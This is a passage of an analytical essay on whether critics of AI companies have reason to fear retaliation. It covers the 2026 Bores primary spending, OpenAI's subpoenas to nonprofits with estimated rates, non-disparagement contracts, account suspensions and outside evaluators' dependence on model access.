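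Bores lost the June 23 Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, 35 percent to 39.1 percent. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* reports that Leading the Future spent $8.15 million against Bores, while groups linked to Anthropic spent $19.26 million supporting him, more than twice as much.

This was arguably retaliation. Fortune (2026) reported before the vote that Bores's legislation had angered the committee, and that he warned the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI. His campaign said the committee's founders wanted to "make an example" of him. He would have been one of 435 House members, so spending $8.15 million is easier to explain if the committee also wanted other politicians to notice.

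But Bores was a legislator as well as a critic. He had put legal duties on AI companies and was asking voters for more power to do so. People who dislike a legislator's laws are supposed to be able to campaign against him. The advertisements could defeat him only by persuading voters, and he and his supporters could reply. Even without resentment, Brockman and the investors would have had a reason to oppose him, because he was likely to write more AI laws in Congress.

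The spending is therefore better described as hard political opposition than as retaliation, even if some donors wanted revenge. It is also difficult to attribute to OpenAI, because a donation from its president is not a decision by the company. The case for calling it retaliation would be stronger if the donors had tried to get Bores fired from a private job or had sued him over his speeches. If the committee's spending counts as punishment, the larger sum spent in support of Bores might count as a reward. Spending on either side could influence how other legislators vote on AI.

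It is unclear whether the campaign deterred anyone. Bores became nationally known because the committee had made him its top target, and Axios concluded that his defeat was not a sign that future candidates would back away from AI safety. After the primary, Fortune (2026) reported that AI companies had got very little in return for their spending across 35 elections. Super PACs favoring lighter regulation had spent $22 million in the 2026 elections, and those favoring safety nearly $28 million. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, told Fortune it was "still pretty early" to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure.

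Although Bores came close to winning, a state legislator with less money behind them might expect the $8 million in attacks without the $19 million in support, and decide not to work on AI legislation.

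## Does the record justify the fear?

A critic who decides to keep quiet can defend the decision with an argument that has four premises:

1. AI companies have punished critics.
2. Past cases predict how a company would treat this critic.
3. The punishment would do serious harm.
4. Silence would avoid it.

The argument depends on all four premises. It also concerns only prudence, so someone could accept them all and still think they had a duty to speak.

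### Have companies punished critics?

Few of the known cases are clearly retaliation. The strongest examples are Midjourney's first ban of Reid Southen, Google's abrupt removal of Timnit Gebru, Sam Altman's attempt to get Helen Toner off OpenAI's board, and the parts of OpenAI's subpoenas that had no use in the Musk case. X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate probably belongs with them, but X was not an AI developer when it sued. This is a short list for an industry that thousands of people have criticized in public. In most other cases, the company has a plausible reason or outsiders know too little to judge.

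Critics don't need proof of a company's motive before deciding to be careful. The companies hold most of the evidence, so there has probably been more retaliation than anyone can prove.

A prudent critic deciding whether to speak would also count harms that aren't retaliation, if speaking makes them more likely. For example, an article might alert a company to a violation that it would punish in anyone, and the researcher might lose an account they could have kept by not publishing. A mistaken ban by an automatic filter doesn't count, because it would have happened anyway. Speaking has sometimes made harm more likely, so the premise is true, but it leaves open how often this happens.

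### How many of OpenAI's opponents received subpoenas

The campaign against OpenAI's restructuring offers a rare chance to estimate how often critics are subpoenaed, because the opponents signed their names. The signatories of *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an April letter to two attorneys general, include people from ten nonprofits. OpenAI later subpoenaed two of the ten, Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Another 27 organizations had signed the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025) in January. Of these, only the foundation is known to have been subpoenaed. By April this California coalition had about 60 members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025).

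If the two campaigns did not overlap, they had about 70 organizations between them. Adding the other four known recipients and Public Citizen, which repeatedly urged California's attorney general to reject OpenAI's plans, brings the total to about 75. The seven known recipients are about 9 percent of that total.

The true rate may be lower. A third open letter, published at openai-transparency.org on August 4, 2025, was signed by "dozens of nonprofits," according to Encode (2025). If 40 of them had signed nothing earlier, the total would be 115 and the rate about 6 percent. The count of 75 also includes a few groups only because OpenAI subpoenaed them, and leaves out similar groups that it did not subpoena. But some recipients may not have disclosed their subpoenas, and each of those would raise the rate by about one percentage point.

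Reported subpoenas were far more common among organizations that led a campaign than among those that joined one, a difference the average does not show. Five organizations led these letters, and OpenAI subpoenaed all of them except LatinoProsperity. Nathan Calvin of Encode was a lead author of the April letter, and Tyler Whitmer, the president of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, was one of its organizers, according to the biographical note to Dorff and Whitmer's *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*. The Midas Project helped organize the August letter, and the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity led the California coalition. Another 33 organizations backed the January and April letters, and none has reported a subpoena.

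Five is a tiny sample. If it were random, the 95 percent range for the underlying rate would run from about 28 percent to over 99 percent. For the 33 others, the calculation used earlier for evaluators gives an upper bound of about 9 percent. The gap between the two groups is still too wide to be due to chance. But it is weak evidence of motive, because a company would target the organizers whether it wanted to punish a campaign or find out who was coordinating it.

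How harshly a group criticized OpenAI seems to have mattered less. OpenAI subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation even though its chief executive, Fred Blackwell, had said in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*, "We are not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit." The Tech Oversight Project, which signed the April letter, announced in *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it had released *The OpenAI Files* jointly with The Midas Project. Of the two, only The Midas Project is known to have received a subpoena.

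The 9 percent figure covers only one company and one kind of harm. It excludes the personal subpoenas to people such as Calvin, and any group that stayed out of the campaign because it was afraid of OpenAI. It also counts adverse acts whether or not they were retaliatory, and OpenAI had a fair reason to ask the Future of Life Institute about Musk's donations.

OpenAI could send subpoenas only because it was in a lawsuit. If a future campaign had a one in five chance (an invented figure) of coinciding with a suit like Musk's, the risk of a subpoena would fall from 9 percent to about 2 percent for an average participant, and from 80 percent to 16 percent for an organizer. Discovery in the Musk case has closed, so anyone who expects the 2025 rate to apply next year is probably too worried about subpoenas. Dismissals and account closures don't require a lawsuit, and nobody has a comparable count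 for those.

### Risk by critic and company

The table lists the main known cases by kind of critic. The last column is a rough judgment about open retaliation in late 2026.

| Kind of critic | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Others, including social media | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy nonprofits | Subpoenas to seven; a complaint to a regulator about one of them | No known case | No known case | X sued two watchdogs | Low for signers, higher for organizers during a lawsuit |
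| Former staff | Lifelong bans on criticism, mostly lifted in 2024 | Some bans, not tied to vested equity | Bans remain in older UK contracts | No known case | Low for opinions, higher for confidential facts |
| Current staff | Several disputed dismissals | No known case | Gebru and Margaret Mitchell lost their jobs | Disputes at xAI and Microsoft | Highest, especially for sharing information |
| Researchers with ordinary accounts | Suspensions, with details withheld | Suspensions, with details withheld | No known case | Midjourney banned Southen | Moderate, and hard to tell from routine enforcement |
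| Outside evaluators | One volunteer tester removed in 2022 | No known case | No known case | Facebook cut off New York University researchers | Low |

OpenAI is the only company with an entry in every row of its column, and part of the reason is its own conduct rather than heavier news coverage. Both OpenAI and Anthropic asked people not to criticize them, but only OpenAI threatened equity those people had already earned. Altman also objected to Toner's paper in writing, and someone working for OpenAI chose to ask nonprofits about state legislation.

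The lawsuit explains the largest group of cases. No other leading developer was in a lawsuit where it could argue that nonprofits' messages were relevant, so nobody knows whether Anthropic or Google would have behaved better in OpenAI's position. OpenAI also had more opponents because it was trying to restructure a charity, and a company with more opponents will have proportionally more cases even if it treats each one the same way other companies do.

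The record also depends on how much attention each company received. Anthropic's non-disparagement terms became public a few weeks after OpenAI's, when people were already asking about such contracts. Google DeepMind's did not make the news until November 2026, and reporters might have found them two years earlier if they had looked as hard at Google. Without the subpoenas, OpenAI would still have the worst record among the leading developers, but by a smaller margin. "No known case" should reassure Anthropic's critics a little, but less than if Anthropic had faced the same lawsuit and scrutiny as OpenAI.

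### How serious the harm would be

Many of OpenAI's critics have carried on much as before. Don Howard, whose James Irvine Foundation signed the January 2025 letter, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy a year later that the OpenAI Foundation's first grants were "an embarrassingly small amount of money". In March 2026, a coalition that included the privacy group EPIC (2026) urged OpenAI to withdraw its California ballot initiative on child safety. In May, the California coalition asked the state's attorney general to reopen his agreement with the company (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). The organizers of the April 2025 letter published another long critique in September 2026.

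Nonprofits also have other sources of funding. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* describes an alliance that includes the Ford and Mellon foundations. One former employee, Devin Kim, has led a nonprofit since xAI fired him.

These examples overrepresent people who coped, because a group that closed or switched topics after a legal threat would not be publishing letters in 2026. Averages can also mislead. If fighting a subpoena costs $50,000, a 9 percent chance of that bill costs $4,500 on average, which many nonprofits could bear. But the full bill would have taken most of The Midas Project's income for a year. People usually insure against rare, ruinous losses, but Tyler Johnston could not.

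The loss to researchers is harder to measure. The AI researcher David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that for some people without model access, "It feels like the work you're doing is less relevant". Researchers may overestimate what they would lose, since some company employees say in the same article that they have little more access than academics do. This doesn't apply to an evaluator whose whole method depends on unreleased models.

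Retaliation would seriously harm a current employee, an evaluator or a very small nonprofit. It would mostly be a nuisance to a professor who studies models that anyone can download, or to a large foundation with its own lawyers.

### What silence and publicity achieve

Staying silent offers less protection than it seems to. OpenAI threatened departing staff in its exit papers even if they had never criticized the company, and automatic filters close the accounts of people who have expressed no public opinions. Going quiet after being punished also does little to undo the punishment. If Encode had dropped its support for SB 53 on the evening the sheriff's deputy came, it would still have had to answer two subpoenas.

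People who stay silent can also lose the protection that publicity offers. The best example is OpenAI's exit agreements. By its own account, the company had known about the threat to vested equity for weeks, but it began releasing former staff only after Vox's report. Publicity almost certainly caused the reversal, or at least made it come much sooner. A later letter to OpenAI, published by Senator Schatz's office, cites Vox's reporting and includes a question about whether the company would let government agencies test its next model before release.

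It is harder to show that publicity helped the subpoenaed nonprofits. The story got wide coverage, and Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, criticized the company over it. But Governor Newsom signed SB 53 before Calvin told his full story. The first press report had appeared earlier in September, and nothing suggests that it affected Newsom's decision. By Calvin's account, OpenAI had also gone quiet about Encode's objection before he posted his thread. The company completed its restructuring later in October despite the bad press. No new subpoenas to critics have come to light since. OpenAI may have learned a lesson, but the end of discovery would explain this equally well.

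Encode gained more from continuing its ordinary work. SB 53 became law, and Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI now faces penalties under the law if it fails to follow its own governance framework. Calvin said nothing about the subpoenas for two months, but he kept talking about the bill. The argument for caution supports waiting for a better moment to complain much better than it supports giving up the criticism.

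Publicity also helps people with connections more than others. Peter Steinberger, who had a large following, got his Claude account back within hours. Southen and Tim Boucher, who had smaller audiences, did not get their Midjourney accounts back, despite press coverage of both. The difference is not conclusive, because Anthropic had probably suspended Steinberger by mistake. But OpenAI followed a similar pattern with Sora, its video generator. Fortune (2025) reported that the company cracked down on fake videos of public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. only after family estates and an actors' union protested.

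A small organization can still be well connected. Encode was tiny, but it had free lawyers, famous allies and a general counsel whose posts went viral. The Midas Project was even smaller, and the attention brought Johnston sympathy as well as trouble over insurance. A researcher with no allies might face similar trouble without the sympathy.

Accusations are also easier to verify when there is a document. Calvin could point to a subpoena and Vox could print an exit agreement, so readers did not have to take anyone's word for what OpenAI had demanded. Someone whose emails to a company go unanswered has no such document to publish.

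### Three views of the fear

William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both formerly of OpenAI, signed the 2024 letter that called the fear of retaliation reasonable. Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment who had served on a commission that advised OpenAI on its philanthropy, had a similar worry and no obvious reason to exaggerate it. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the subpoenas were "distressing" and that he was troubled by what they signaled to other nonprofits. The fear is justified for people with something specific to lose, as Saunders and Ziegler had while OpenAI's exit terms were in force. It is less justified for the dozens of groups that only signed a letter.

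Others think the fear has become an excuse. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elmore, an activist, wrote of "a serious courage problem" in the effective altruism community, which includes many people who work on AI safety. She described people who were afraid to go against AI companies, or afraid of losing "legitimacy" if they weren't associated with them. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) makes a related complaint about people who warned of "downside risks" and advised campaigners to stick to current issues. Alfour's group, ControlAI, ignored the advice and briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, 112 of whom backed its campaign for binding regulation.

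ControlAI's results are good evidence that blunt advocacy can work, but weaker evidence about retaliation, because a group that lobbies legislators needs nothing from an AI company. Company employees are a harder test. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) argued that worried employees should openly oppose the race to build more capable AI. In the discussion on LessWrong, someone who works on capabilities at Anthropic called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and favored a much slower pace. Some employees can evidently write this under their own names or usual pseudonyms. But the comment was about the whole industry and praised Anthropic's influence in it, so it was much safer than accusing the company of breaking a promise.

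Elmore is probably right that some people blame the companies for their own caution when it has other causes. A wish to look respectable, or to be hired one day, can feel like fear of punishment. But it would be unfair to call an employee a coward for weighing the loss of a salary and unvested equity.

On the remaining view, the main danger is that companies will quietly stop working with a critic. Beth Barnes of METR counted this as part of the companies' informal power. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay attacking the whole practice of evaluating models for AI companies, gives the example of evaluators who worry that if they speak out they will lose API access, the connection their software uses to reach a model. One commenter rejected the essay's complaint about people moving between evaluators and companies, but thought this was a much better criticism.

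Companies have not done much to remove the worry. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and that their policies often discouraged it. Apollo Research (2026) says that several companies have provided early access to models voluntarily. Still, companies keep inviting outsiders to test their models. OpenAI says it arranged a broad set of external tests for GPT-5 and gave testers early versions of the model.

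If critics most feared quiet exclusion, those who need access should be gentler than those who don't. This is roughly true: Encode and The Midas Project attack OpenAI by name, while METR, which needs access, has avoided inviting comparisons between companies. But METR may also be gentler because it knows more, or because neutral experts generally write that way. A better test would follow the same evaluators over time. If they became noticeably blunter after they stopped needing access, and their views had not otherwise changed, the need for access was probably restraining their criticism.
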